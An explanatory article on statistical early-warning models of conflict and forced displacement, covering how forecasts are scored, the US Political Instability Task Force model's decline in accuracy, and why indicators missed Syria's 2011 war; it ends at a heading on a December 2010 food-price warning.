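# Early-warning models of conflict and displacement: how they work and how well they have anticipated migrant crises

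## What the models forecast and how their forecasts are scored

An early-warning model of conflict or displacement is a statistical model that turns current data on a country or district into a forecast, or a risk score, for a future crisis. Governments use such models to judge where violence may break out. Aid agencies use them to place staff, shelter and money before people arrive. The agencies call this anticipatory action, which means releasing aid on the basis of a forecast, before the crisis or its worst effects. *Global early warning system on forced displacement*, a project of the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), mapped more than 100 early-warning systems in operation across all the major kinds of hazard. For conflict alone, *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (Rød, Gåsste and Hegre, 2024) found that the systems vary considerably in their main settings but overlap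 a good deal on which countries carry the highest risk. That overlap means little if those countries are already at war, and it is harder to establish whether the models can do more than name them.

UNHCR's *Figures at a glance* reports that 118.2 million people were displaced by persecution, conflict and violence at the end of June 2026. They included 41.7 million refugees and others in need of protection abroad, 8.6 million asylum seekers and 69.4 million people displaced inside their own countries. Some Palestinians in Gaza belong to two of these groups but are counted once in the total. The total, about one person in 70 worldwide, was slightly higher than the 117.8 million at the end of 2025 but lower than the 123.2 million that UNHCR's *10 things to know about the Global Trends* (2026) gives for the end of 2024.

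### Refugees, asylum seekers, internally displaced people and migrants

A refugee is a person outside their own country who cannot safely return and so needs another state's protection. The 1951 Refugee Convention covers people with a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Regional agreements are broader. The Cartagena Declaration of 1984, which many Latin American countries have written into law, also covers people who flee generalised violence, foreign aggression or internal conflict, according to UNHCR's glossary. An asylum seeker has asked for protection and is waiting for a decision, and may be refused.

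An internally displaced person has fled home but has not crossed a national border. The term gives nobody a legal status, according to UNHCR's *IDP definition* (2025), because these people keep the rights they already had as citizens or residents. The definition comes from the UN's Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement and covers people who flee war or disasters, as well as those who leave to avoid violence that has not yet reached them. Most people who flee never cross a border, according to UNHCR's *Mid-Year Trends*, so a model that counts only border crossings misses most displaced people.

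Counting rules also differ. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC), a research body that works with the Norwegian Refugee Council, counts people displaced by disasters, while UNHCR excludes them from its statistics. IDMC's *2026 Global report on internal displacement* (2026) put the number of people living in internal displacement at 82.2 million at the end of 2025, of whom nearly 13.6 million had fled disasters.

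The 82.2 million is a displacement stock, the number of people displaced at a given date. A displacement flow is the number who flee during a period. IDMC recorded 62.2 million internal movements during 2025, counting a person forced to move three times as three movements. Stock and flow can differ widely. Nearly 1.1 million people fled within Lebanon in the first half of 2026, but 732,600 returned after the April ceasefire, and UNHCR put the stock at 430,600 at the end of June. A forecast of 430,000 would have been right for the stock but too low by more than half for the flow.

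Asylum applications are also a flow, and governments record them, but they are a poor measure of how many people fled. UNHCR warns that some countries protect whole groups at registration, without individual applications, and that others grant temporary protection instead. Some governments also count cases, which may be whole families, while others count people. In one of UNHCR's examples, a country switched from counting cases to counting people between 2020 and 2021, and its applications appeared to rise, but figures adjusted for an average of 1.4 people per case showed a fall.

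"Migrant" is the loosest of the four words. The UN's migration agency, IOM, uses it for anyone who moves away from their usual home, inside a country or across a border, for any reason and any length of time. International law does not define it. There were about 281 million international migrants in 2020, most of whom had not moved because of a crisis. UNHCR objects to treating refugees as a type of migrant because, according to its *Asylum and migration*, international law protects refugees specifically, and calling them something else can put their lives in danger.

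To forecast a "migrant crisis", a modeller first has to define it by choosing a quantity (people who leave, people who arrive or people displaced at a given date), a place, a period and usually a threshold. For example, the economists Hannes Mueller, Christopher Rauh and colleagues, who work together as EconAI, define a crisis as more than 500 people per million inhabitants fleeing a country in a year, according to workshop slides in UNHCR's *CLIFDEW-GRID* (2025).

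This definition gives a correct warning for Yemen in 2015 the same score as one for Rwanda in 1994, although Rwanda's outflow was far larger. In the same slides, Rwanda rose from 439 per million in 1993, just below the line, to 343,286 in 1994, about a third of its population. Syria crossed the line in 2011 with 559 and reached 105,400 in 2012. Yemen rose from 61 in 2014 to 760 in 2015, then fell back below the line to 472 in 2016 while its war continued. The measure counts only people who leave the country, and most Yemenis displaced by the war stayed in Yemen.

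### From conditions to violence, flight and arrival

Most of these models are based on a rough causal story in which social, economic and political conditions make violence more likely, violence makes people flee, and those who flee end up in particular places. UNHCR's project on Africa adds a step at the start. The hypothesis in its slides is that slow climate change destroys livelihoods, people then compete over what is left, and this competition leads to political tension, conflict and flight.

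Each link in the chain is weak, including the one from conditions to violence. In any given year, far more countries are poor, divided and badly governed than go to war, and those conditions hardly change between the year before a war and the year it starts. They therefore help to identify the places at risk but give little idea of when war will start. UNHCR's *Modelling gridded forced displacement across Africa* (2026) argues that environmental stress, local conflict, the economy and social vulnerability also combine differently from place to place, in ways that national averages do not capture. UNHCR therefore divides the region into cells of half a degree, roughly 55 kilometres on a side.

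The link between violence and flight is no firmer. *An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement* (Henningsen, 2025) identifies this as the central difficulty, because models can now forecast conflict with high accuracy but it is often unclear which events will cause large numbers of people to flee. The effect of a given battle on displacement depends heavily on the surrounding conditions. Part of the reason is that people differ in their aspiration to move and their capability to do so, a distinction from migration research that the climate scientist Michael Puma used at the UNHCR workshop. A family with no money, no legal route and a sick grandparent may stay through heavy shelling, while a family with relatives abroad may leave at the first rumour. People also flee countries that are not at war. By UNHCR's count, seven in ten refugees and others in need of protection come from six countries.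 One of these is Venezuela, where people left because of economic collapse and a repressive government rather than a civil war.

The safest guess about where refugees will go is a neighbouring country, since 65 per cent of refugees live in one that borders their own. Which neighbour they choose, and how many travel further, depends on border policy, family ties, cost and law, any of which can change within weeks. In *Forecasting Forced Displacement Flows Using Machine Learning with Text Data* (Talvi Robledo, Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2026), the intensity of online searches for migration terms tied to a particular destination is a central predictor of who later goes there.

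Uncertainty multiplies at each step of a forecast. Suppose, hypothetically, that a country has a 30 per cent chance of war, that a war there has a 50 per cent chance of driving out more than 100,000 people, and that there is a 40 per cent chance that most of them would go to one particular neighbour. The chance that the neighbour receives most of such an exodus is then 6 per cent. If each of the three estimates is a fifth too high, the result is 73 per cent too high.

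Some of the uncertainty comes from outside the chain. IOM's *Migration forecasting* (2016), a briefing by the demographer Jakub Bijak, points to definitions of migration that vary between countries, statistics that are sketchy even within the European Union, and the lack of a theory that covers every form of migration. Better data would help with some of this, but less with Bijak's last reason, that migrants decide for themselves whether, where and when to go.

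### What goes into a model and what comes out

The oldest inputs are structural indicators, which are slow-changing measures such as infant mortality, income or type of government. The economic ones come from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and many of the political ones come from V-Dem, a research project that scores how democratic countries are.

Event data are dated records of clashes, protests and deaths. Researchers at ACLED and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) compile most of the event data that forecasters use, largely from news reports. These data can change from one week to the next. A district that no reporter can reach may look peaceful in the data.

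Models can use news text directly, without anyone first coding events from it. The EconAI team uses more than six million newspaper articles dating back to 1989. A topic model, which groups words by how often they occur together, reduces the articles to a few themes and gives the share of each country's coverage that falls under each theme. Coverage can shift towards tension before anyone has died. Search data work in a similar way. The team tracks more than 400 keywords, including "visa" and "embassy", in 197 languages from 2004 on, but these data only capture people who are online.

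Past displacement is usually the most powerful input, because flows in one year strongly predict flows in the next. Talvi Robledo and colleagues name sparse yearly data and reporting delays as the main obstacles to forecasting. UNHCR publishes final figures for a calendar year the following June, and provisional figures for the first half of a year in October or November. A modeller forecasting the coming year in January 2027 will therefore have final figures only up to December 2025.

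To build a model, researchers use an algorithm to find combinations of inputs that were associated with crises in past years. A common algorithm is gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers then enter the latest data to get a forecast for a chosen horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast looks.

The models produce rankings, probabilities or numbers of people. A ranking orders countries or districts by risk, which can help an agency decide where to look first but does not show whether the top place has a 5 per cent or a 95 per cent chance of crisis. A probability gives that chance, and users can turn it into a yes-or-no warning by choosing a cut-off. Budget officers want a number of people because they need to know how many tents and rations to fund. The Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement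 Forecast 2026* (2026) provides such numbers, using 148 indicators to forecast cumulative displacement one to three years ahead. Careful forecasters add a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability.

### Continuation, escalation and onset

Forecasting that Somalia will still have a conflict next year is a very different achievement from forecasting that a peaceful country will have its first. The Somalia forecast is one of continuation. Hegre et al. (2020), who run the VIEWS system for forecasting political violence, made several such forecasts, predicting near-constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo up to the end of 2022. Escalation means that an existing crisis gets sharply worse. Onset is the start of a crisis in a place that was below the crisis threshold in the previous period. A hard onset follows several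 quiet years, so there is little recent violence or flight to predict it from.

EconAI's yearly counts for 190 countries give an idea of the proportions.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries in crisis | 38 | 38 | 35 | 55 | 73 |
| Onsets (below the threshold the year before) | 1 | 5 | 6 | 22 | 18 |
| Hard onsets (below it for three years) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 16 |

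All 55 countries that were in crisis in 2022 were still in crisis in 2023, and 18 more had entered crisis, for a total of 73. A naive forecast, the simplest baseline, usually predicts that the next period will be like the last. For 2023, this forecast would have identified 55 of the 73 crises with no false alarms and classified 172 of 190 countries correctly. It would have missed all 18 new crises, because a forecast of no change cannot predict an onset.

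A model that mixes the three kinds of case can therefore look impressive just by forecasting continuation. Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems*, on aid for conflict displacement, describes the forecasting models as tools that do not necessarily seek to predict entirely new crises and instead identify places where known drivers are present. Such forecasts are useful because long crises need money too. Even among the onsets that EconAI labels "hard", most followed a year with displacement just under the threshold or many deaths. Those with neither are much harder to forecast.

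### Accuracy, precision and recall

Accuracy, the most familiar score, is the share of all cases that a model gets right. It is misleading for forecasts of new crises because they are rare. Suppose 5 of 190 countries have a new crisis in a given year. A model that never warns of a crisis misses all 5 but is right about the other 185 countries, an accuracy of 97%. A model that warns of 20 countries, including 4 of the 5 that have crises, is right about 173, an accuracy of 91%.

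| | Never warns | Warns of 20 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Crises warned of | 0 | 4 |
| Crises missed | 5 | 1 |
| False warnings | 0 | 16 |
| Quiet countries left alone | 185 | 169 |
| Accuracy | 185/190 = 97% | 173/190 = 91% |
| Precision | none (no warnings) | 4/20 = 20% |
| Recall | 0/5 = 0% | 4/5 = 80% |

A model that never warns can have the highest accuracy and still be useless. Precision, the share of warnings that proved right, and recall, the share of crises that the model warned of, distinguish it from a model that gives useful warnings. Precision should be compared with the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases a model looks at. Here the base rate is 5 in 190, or 2.6 per cent, so a precision of 20 per cent is nearly eight times what random guessing would achieve. Picking 20 countries at random would catch only about 0.5 crises on average.

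The second model is better if missing a crisis does more than four times the harm of a false alarm, since 4 true warnings would then outweigh 16 false ones. This is surely the case when a warning leads only to a phone call to a field office, but perhaps not when it leads to moving a warehouse of food.

Users can shift the balance between precision and recall by changing the probability cut-off for a warning. In EconAI's test on the 18 onsets of 2023, a cut-off of 0.6 gave 2 correct warnings and no false ones, and missed 16 crises. Lowering the cut-off to 0.02 gave 11 correct warnings and 15 false ones, and missed 7 crises. Precision fell from 100 to 42 per cent and recall rose from 11 to 61 per cent, so quoting only one of these figures can give a misleading picture of the model.

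### AUROC and calibration

The AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen crisis case above a randomly chosen quiet one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the invented year, the 5 crisis countries and 185 quiet ones form 925 pairs. If the 16 false warnings are at the top of the model's list, the 4 correct ones come next, and the fifth crisis is in 40th place, the model has 99 pairs in the wrong order and 826 in the right one. Its AUROC is then 0.89, which is fairly high even though four-fifths of its warnings were wrong.

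The AUROC does not depend on how rare the event is. If another 185 quiet countries were added and scored just like the first 185, it would stay at 0.89, but false warnings would double to 32 and precision would drop to 11 per cent. This stability is useful, but it can mislead an agency that has to act on the list, because the AUROC would not reflect the extra false warnings.

Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a model gives 40 countries a 10 per cent chance each, about four of them should have a crisis. A model can rank countries well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every probability, for example, would leave the order of the countries and the AUROC unchanged but make well-calibrated probabilities much too low. A model that gave all 190 countries a 2.6 per cent chance would be calibrated in a year when five of them had a crisis,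 but it would not show which countries were most at risk. A planner weighing acting against waiting needs both good calibration and good ranking.

A 90 per cent prediction interval should likewise contain the true value nine times in ten. A single miss is weak evidence that the intervals are wrong. Bijak's example for Germany gave wide ranges for immigration, but the 2 million people who arrived in 2015 still fell outside the 95 per cent range. He notes that such a range should fail in about one year in 20 and that 2015 may have been more extreme than that. Checking many forecasts together is a better test, though the average can hide poor results in the cases that matter. EconAI's 99 per cent intervals for yearly flows between pairs of countries contained the true value 91 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the year. But most pairs of countries have no flow at all, which is easy to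 predict. For flows of more than 10,000 people, the intervals contained the true value only 44 per cent of the time.

These scores also depend on when the forecast was made. A hindcast is a forecast made afterwards for a past date, and is meant to use only data from before that date. A live forecast is published before the outcome is known. Modellers can produce many hindcasts quickly, but they already know the outcomes, and data from the test period can leak into the model. Both problems can make a model look more accurate than it is. Live forecasts avoid them but accumulate slowly. At five onsets a year, a team needs ten years to collect fifty cases.

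## The US Political Instability Task Force model and its loss of accuracy

In 1994 US Vice President Al Gore asked for research into why states collapse. The CIA funded it and hired academics as consultants, in a group first called the State Failure Task Force and later the Political Instability Task Force. They tried to forecast which stable countries would break down about two years later. Their work linked conditions in a country to later violence but did not forecast how many people would flee. It is still a good test of the hardest part of early warning, which is identifying countries at risk before a crisis begins.

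The task force built a data set of more than 1,200 variables going back to 1955. The US government required it to leave the United States out of every analysis, according to *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001). An early model used only three predictors: democracy, openness to trade and infant mortality (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021, *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*).

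### How the 2010 model works

In 2010 Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, published the task force's best-known model. It forecasts the onset of "instability", which covers three kinds of event:

- A civil war counts if it kills at least 1,000 people in all and at least 100 a year.
- An adverse regime change is usually a sharp turn towards authoritarian rule, meaning a fall of six or more points within three years on the 21-point Polity scale of autocracy and democracy. Collapses of central authority, radical revolutions and the contested break-up of a state also count.
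- A genocide or politicide is a sustained campaign by a state or its agents to destroy an ethnic or political group.

Events that overlap, or that follow one another within five years, form a single episode. A new onset can therefore occur only after at least five years without instability, which makes every onset a hard onset. Goldstone and colleagues counted 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003. The data cover about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), so the base rate of onsets was 1.9 per cent.

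The definition of instability is broad for anyone interested in displacement. It counts Belarus in 1995 and Zambia in 1996 as onsets because of changes in how they were governed, and each weighs as much in the model's scores as the start of civil war in Congo-Brazzaville in 1997.

Because there were so few onsets to study, the team borrowed a method from medicine, where researchers compare each patient who has a rare disease with a few similar people who do not. They matched each onset with three country-years drawn at random from the same region and year, using only countries that had been stable for several years before and after. In their example, a country in sub-Saharan Africa breaks down in 1969, its three matches come from countries in the region that were stable from 1965 to 1971, and the data for all four are from 1967. Without this matching, the model might have picked up little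 more than the fact that Africa has had more wars than Europe. The final sample had 117 onsets and 351 stable matches, and two further random draws of matches gave almost the same results.

The team then used a form of logistic regression that compares each onset with its matches and estimates how much each trait multiplies the odds of an onset. Income, inequality, inflation, ethnic diversity and oil exports did not improve the forecasts, which left four predictors in the model.

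| Trait | Compared with | Odds of an onset multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 36.9 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 (not statistically significant) |
| Armed conflict in four or more neighbouring states | Conflict in fewer | 22.0 |
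| Infant mortality at the 75th percentile | 25th percentile | 6.6 |
| State-led discrimination against a minority | None | 1.9 |

Regime type is by far the strongest predictor. A partial democracy holds competitive elections that are not fully free, or restricts political participation. It has factionalism if rival blocs treat national politics as winner-takes-all, as in Thailand before the 2006 coup. If an autocracy has a 1 per cent chance of an onset, or odds of 1 to 99, an otherwise identical partial democracy with factionalism has odds 36.9 times as high, which is a chance of about 27 per cent. The estimates are rough, and the multiplier for neighbours at war could be anywhere from 3 to 142, because only 11 of the 117 onsets occurred in such a neighbourhood.

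The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the coding of factionalism already counts low-level violence, such as the intimidation of voters, so the model may partly be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues tested this by adding separate measures of unrest and violence. The effect of regime type hardly changed, which answers the objection to the extent that those measures capture the violence the coders considered.

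With a cut-off that balanced missed onsets against false alarms, the model correctly classified about 80 per cent of the onsets and 82 per cent of the stable cases. When the team used data from four years before the onset instead of two, accuracy was still 75 per cent, partly because the model relies heavily on structural indicators, which hardly change over two years.

Probabilities taken directly from the matched sample are far too high, because a quarter of its cases are onsets, compared with about one in fifty in the real world. King and Zeng, in the first independent review of the task force, found this error in its early reports and judged its claims about forecasting performance exaggerated. The task force had used a cut-off of 26 per cent for its warnings, which corresponded to a real probability of only 1.6 per cent. Warning at such a low probability makes sense only if missing a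 failure is about 60 times as bad as a false alarm. King and Zeng also said that the task force had collected the best data on state failure to date, and that the error was easy to correct. Goldstone and colleagues corrected it before they ranked countries.

### The test on 1995 to 2004

Goldstone and colleagues then asked how well an analyst in 1994 would have done with the model. They fitted it to data up to that year and ranked all eligible countries by their risk of an onset in 1995, using 1993 values for the predictors. They added the 1995 data, refitted the model and ranked the countries for 1996, repeating the process each year up to 2004. Countries with ongoing instability were not eligible, so predicting that a war would continue did not count toward the model's accuracy.

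Of the 21 onsets in those ten years, 18 (86 per cent) were in countries that the model had placed in the top fifth, including 14 in the top tenth. None were in the bottom two-fifths.

| | Onset | No onset |
|---|---|---|
| In the top fifth | 18 | 233 |
| Not in the top fifth | 3 | 992 |

The 233 false alarms matter as much to a user as the 18 correct warnings. About 125 countries were eligible each year, so the top fifth was a list of about 25, of which on average fewer than two had an onset in the forecast year. Precision was 7.2 per cent, about four times the base rate of 1.7 per cent in this test, but 13 warnings were still wrong for each one that was right. Acting on the whole list is therefore worthwhile only if a missed onset does at least 13 times the harm of a false alarm.

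The article's claim of "over 80% accuracy" is correct but is weak evidence that the model can forecast instability, because a model that never issued a warning would have been 98 per cent accurate.

Some of the warnings counted as false were only early. Goldstone and colleagues counted a warning as correct only if the onset came in the forecast year, but they estimated that almost half of the countries that enter the top tenth have an onset within five years. The list could therefore be more useful to a government planning over five years than the precision figure suggests.

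The test also had a weakness, because the team re-estimated the model's weights using only past data but had already chosen the four predictors using the whole period from 1955 to 2003. Seventeen of the 21 onsets were in the data that guided this choice. The team added the other four later, so they are a cleaner test, and the model placed three of them in the top fifth. This is encouraging, but four cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

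### What happened after 2004

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, reran the model on the following decade, 2005 to 2014. Only 35.3 per cent of onsets occurred in countries the model had ranked in the top fifth for risk. The model missed Syria's war.

Picking a fifth of the countries at random would catch 20 per cent of onsets on average, so the model had gone from more than four times as good as chance to less than twice as good. The later figure of 35.3 per cent matches 6 onsets caught out of 17, and 17 onsets would fit the usual rate of about two a year. If those are the counts, a drop this large from 18 out of 21 would happen by luck only about once in 500 times. A random list would catch 6 or more of the 17 about one time in ten, so the later result is only weak evidence that the model was still better than guessing.

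The top fifth is an arbitrary cutoff, and a country just below it counts as a complete miss. Bowlsby and colleagues therefore also calculated the AUROC, which uses the whole ranking. They did this over a moving ten-year window to see whether the model had ever been steadily accurate. They found that its performance varied a great deal, peaked in 1995 to 2004, and was relatively poor in the most recent period.

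The published test therefore overstated the model's overall accuracy, although Goldstone and colleagues could not have known it. They sensibly used the latest ten years of data they had, which turned out to be the model's best decade. A single test period, even one kept separate from the data used for fitting, cannot show how much a model's accuracy varies from one period to another.

The model's accuracy still declined when Bowlsby and colleagues excluded the Arab uprisings of 2011 from their calculations, so the uprisings alone cannot explain the decline. They were a plausible cause because they broke out in autocracies, while the model assigns the highest risk to partial democracies with factionalism.

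Bowlsby and colleagues also checked two models by other teams to see whether they had the same problem. One, by co-author Chenoweth and the political scientist Jay Ulfelder, forecasts nonviolent uprisings. The other, by Håvard Hegre and colleagues, forecasts the onset and continuation of armed conflict. Both had similar problems, so the task force model's four predictors and matching method are less likely to be the cause. The researchers conclude that the drivers of instability change over time.

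Such a change, often called drift, is hard for any model of rare events to handle because its weights reflect past onsets. If partial democracies broke down often in the 1990s and autocracies do so more often later, a model fitted mainly to the earlier period will overestimate the risk in partial democracies and underestimate it in autocracies. Adding new data each year corrects this only slowly. At two onsets a year, ten onsets of a new kind take five years to accumulate, and would then make up only about 8 per cent of a sample that already holds 117 of the old kind.

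Drift also weakens the argument by Goldstone and colleagues that political institutions matter more than economic conditions. They based it partly on how well the model with regime type forecast, and success in one decade is weaker evidence if the model's accuracy depends on the decade.

### How the modellers and the intelligence agencies judged the forecasts

Ulfelder, a former research director of the task force and co-author of the 2010 model, had described the limits of such forecasts well before Bowlsby and colleagues published their results. In 2012 he reported on a tournament that compared statistical techniques for forecasting political change worldwide. According to his summary, quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Forecasting Political Instability* (2012), most of the techniques gave similar forecasts when they used the same data and theory, and knowledge of the subject and the data improved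 accuracy. The forecasts were good at telling high-risk countries from low-risk ones, but none was very precise, and Ulfelder said it was hard to forecast rare forms of instability as far as two years ahead.

This is close to what the top-fifth list shows, even in its best decade. It also suggests that a better algorithm would not have helped much. The evidence on this is mixed, because King and Zeng had improved on the early task force model partly by using neural networks, while Goldstone and colleagues tried them and found no substantial gain. In an article from the same year, which the political science blog Duck of Minerva summarised, Ulfelder attributed much of the difficulty to data, arguing that forecasters often lack even minimally acceptable data on the likely predictors of wars and revolutions.

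In *Estimating State Instability*, an article in the CIA's journal, Margolis (2012) credited the task force's model and two US Army models with success rates of around 80 per cent, but wrote that such models had little influence on most important decisions. They estimate the probability of a crisis but not its form or scale. The task force groups civil wars, genocides and turns to authoritarian rule together, although each calls for a different response.

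Margolis also applied what he called the "warm Pepsi test" of whether a model provides anything that a bright undergraduate could not supply in exchange for a warm Pepsi. He thought too few models passed, because leaders already know that Somalia or Iraq is fragile. This is a fair criticism of indices that rank countries by their current condition, but it applies less to the task force model, which leaves out countries with ongoing instability and so ranks the less obvious ones. The indices did no better at anticipating the Arab uprisings. From 2007 to 2010 the Failed States Index consistently rated about 120 countries as more at risk than Tunisia, where the uprisings began.

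### What became of the task force

The project's public side shrank after 2010. George Mason University housed the data and analysis until 2012, when Goldstone left, according to the university's *Political Instability Task Force* page. The political scientist Philip Schrodt still listed the task force as active in November 2020, in slides titled *Technical Forecasting of Political Conflict*. Other slides, from his company Parus Analytics, give an AUROC of about 0.8 for the task force's forecasts.

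The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces the Polity scores behind the model's strongest predictor, lost its task force funding on 29 February 2020, after a consultant had developed an algorithm to code the scores automatically. It then held back or delayed updates, and its public data end in 2018. According to Baillie and colleagues, nobody has updated the 2010 model's measure of state-led discrimination since 2009. Anyone outside the task force who wanted to run the model today would have to replace two of its four predictors.

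Much also depends on the people who do the coding, as the center's notes on the United States show. In 2016 the center changed its rating of US political competition to "factional", which it says put the country at high risk under the task force's model. It then recorded an attempted coup in January 2021 and an adverse regime change in 2025. These records are weak evidence of a successful warning, because the same organisation coded both the predictor and the outcome, and the regime change came nine years after the warning, not two. Other analysts would dispute both codings.

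Baillie and colleagues made the most direct attempt to replace the model. They used the task force's list of events, with 109 onsets in 5,421 country-years from 1976 to 2017, and added predictors one at a time until the forecasts stopped improving. The final model used regime type, infant mortality and the number of years since the last instability. They fitted it to only the previous 16 or 17 years, which partly addresses drift because old patterns drop out of the data.

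They chose the predictors using the years 1975 to 1999 and then tested the model on 2000 to 2015, which avoids the weakness in the 2010 test. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the cut-off moves from strict to loose. Random guessing scores about the base rate, here 0.02, and a perfect model scores 1. The new model scored 0.078 for onsets one year ahead and 0.084 for two years ahead, about four times the base rate.

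These scores do not show a return to the accuracy of 1995 to 2004. They are lower than the 0.108 and 0.115 the model scored on the earlier years, and the model tended to forecast too many onsets among the countries it rated most at risk. Baillie and colleagues note that the new scores fall within the range they expected, and take this as a sign that the model will stay reliable. But the range for the one-year model ran from 0.04 to 0.18, so a model could lose more than half its accuracy and still fall within it. Their test also combines the years before 2005 with the decade after, when the old model failed, so it cannot show whether the new model would have done better in that decade.

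## Syria: what the indicators showed before the war and what planners expected after it began

Protests against the government of Bashar al-Assad spread from the southern town of Dara'a in March 2011. The government answered with force, and by 2012 Syria was in a civil war. By November 2016 there were 4.8 million Syrian refugees and more than 6.5 million internally displaced people, according to Bijak's briefing for IOM. The briefing lists the exodus among the events that forecasters could not have predicted. The US task force model did not predict the war, and it predicted only 35.3 per cent of onsets in that decade. Two widely used country indices even showed Syria improving in the years before the war.

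### Two indices that improved before the war

The Failed States Index, now called the Fragile States Index, ranks countries by the pressures that could make the state collapse. The Fund for Peace, a non-profit in Washington, publishes it every year. Werrell, Femia and Sternberg found in *Did We See It Coming?* (2015) that Syria moved from the 33rd most fragile country in 2006 to the 48th in 2010. Egypt, which also had an uprising in 2011, moved from 31st to 49th.

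Part of Syria's 15-place move down the ranking may be due to the list getting longer. The index covered 146 countries in 2006 and 177 by 2011, and a country moves down the ranking if any of the added countries are more fragile than it is. Syria was in the most fragile 23 per cent of the list in 2006 and the most fragile 27 per cent in 2011, a much smaller change than a 15-place move would be on a list of fixed length. But its score also improved, from 87.9 in the 2010 edition to 85.9 in the next, according to the Fund for Peace's *The Failed States Index 2011* (2011).

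To produce the index, the Fund for Peace uses software to search millions of documents a year for signs of more than 100 sub-indicators. Analysts compare the results with other data and turn them into twelve scores, on subjects such as group grievance, the economy and the security forces. Each score goes up to 10, the worst, and the index is their sum.

Adding the scores up lets a gain on one indicator cancel a loss on another. Between 2006 and 2011 Syria improved on population pressure, emigration, uneven development, the economy, the legitimacy of the state and the security forces. It got worse on group grievance, divisions within the elite, refugees and displaced people, and public services. If, hypothetically, each of the six improved by 0.6 points and each of the four worsened by 0.4, the total would fall by 2 points, the same as Syria's improvement between the last two editions, even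 though its social groups were angrier and its elite more divided. But a better economic score may do little to prevent a revolt by people with a grievance against the state.

Some of the improvements may also have been signs of repression. In a police state, a year without unrest may mean that people are content or that they are afraid, and it is hard to tell which from a search of published documents. Werrell and colleagues also suggest that the hardship was mostly rural and that apparent resilience in the cities may have outweighed it in the scores.

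The index was also late. The 2011 edition used data from 2010 and came out in June 2011, three months after the protests began. Until then, the latest edition was from 2010 and used data from 2009. Even the 2010 data gave little warning, since the scores of Syria, Egypt and Libya all improved in the year before their uprisings. Tunisia's score worsened by 2.6 points, one of the largest declines of any country, but its uprising began in December 2010, within the period the index covered.

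The Fund for Peace wrote of the Arab uprisings that the index "did not predict this and nor does it try". It pointed out that the index measures pressure on a state, not the chance of a protest or a change of government at a given moment. This is a reasonable defence of the method but a weaker one of how the organisation presented the index, because the same publication recommends it to policymakers as a tool for early warning of conflict.

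The second index, the Notre Dame Global Adaptation Index, combines a country's vulnerability to climate change with its readiness to adapt. Syria ranked poorly from 1995 on, between 117th and 129th of 178 countries, but its score improved from 2006 to 2010, during one of the worst droughts in its modern history. Its scores for water infrastructure and human habitat improved while farmers were abandoning their land. Only the food score got worse, and it too improved between 2009 and 2011, before the drought had ended.

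Syria's readiness score began to fall sharply in 2010. This was the clearest warning in either index, but the 2010 score could not be published until the year was over, about ten weeks before the protests.

Werrell and colleagues conclude that such indices should give more weight to water, food and climate. Their evidence is thin because they examined only two countries, both of which had uprisings, and they acknowledge that the choice of cases limits their findings. Giving drought more weight would have raised Syria's score, but it would also have raised the scores of dry countries that stayed at peace. Werrell and colleagues did not test how many false alarms that would cause.

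### Why the models rated closed autocracies as safe

*The Next 'Spring' is Certain to Come*, an article on why academics and policymakers failed to foresee the Arab uprisings, examines four leading warning tools: the task force model, the Failed States Index, a World Bank model that explains civil war by greed and grievance, and the work of the International Crisis Group, which relies on analysts in the field. The article attributes the failure mainly to a belief among academics that authoritarian rule makes a country stable.

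The task force model reflects this belief by rating full autocracies as the safest type of government, so a closed autocracy such as Syria started near the bottom of the risk scale. This rating was estimated from data ending in 2003, in which autocracies had broken down less often than other governments. But it was an average over half a century, and it did not show that many autocracies in one region could become unstable within weeks of each other. The model counted trouble in neighbouring countries only if it was armed conflict, so mass protests in Tunisia and Egypt would not have raised Syria's score.

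The article also recommends studying "negative cases", countries where conflict seemed likely but did not become large-scale violence. Min, Singh and colleagues (2017) did this in *Understanding Risk and Resilience to Violent Conflicts*, using a model that forecasts the onset of conflict five years ahead from the level and recent trend of many country characteristics. They compared countries where the model missed a conflict or raised a false alarm with similar countries where the outcome was different.

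The study's first example of a surprising failure is Syria, which a forecaster in 2000 would have expected to remain stable but which was at war by 2012. The model also produced a false alarm for Syria in 1996, using data up to 1991. Syria then resembled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Both had just lost their Cold War backers, depended on natural resources, and had similar levels of political and media freedom. Zaire went to war in 1996, but Syria did not. The researchers attribute the difference to foreign aid that Syria received after joining the US side in the 1991 Gulf War, oil income that paid for cheap food for most of the population, and Zaire's hyperinflation, which had no equivalent in Syria.

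A warning 15 years before the war was too early to be of use to a government or an aid agency, but it suggests that a model could detect Syria's underlying weaknesses long before 2011, and that aid and subsidies may have been hiding them. The Syrian government was already cutting the subsidies in the 1990s. To predict the revolt, a model would have needed an estimate of how far they could fall before people rebelled, and its data contained no earlier Syrian revolt of this kind on which to base that estimate.

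The study reports an accuracy of 96 per cent. A model that never warned of a conflict would have been about 98.5 per cent accurate, because there were 47 onsets in 3,237 country-years.

### The food-price warning of December 2010

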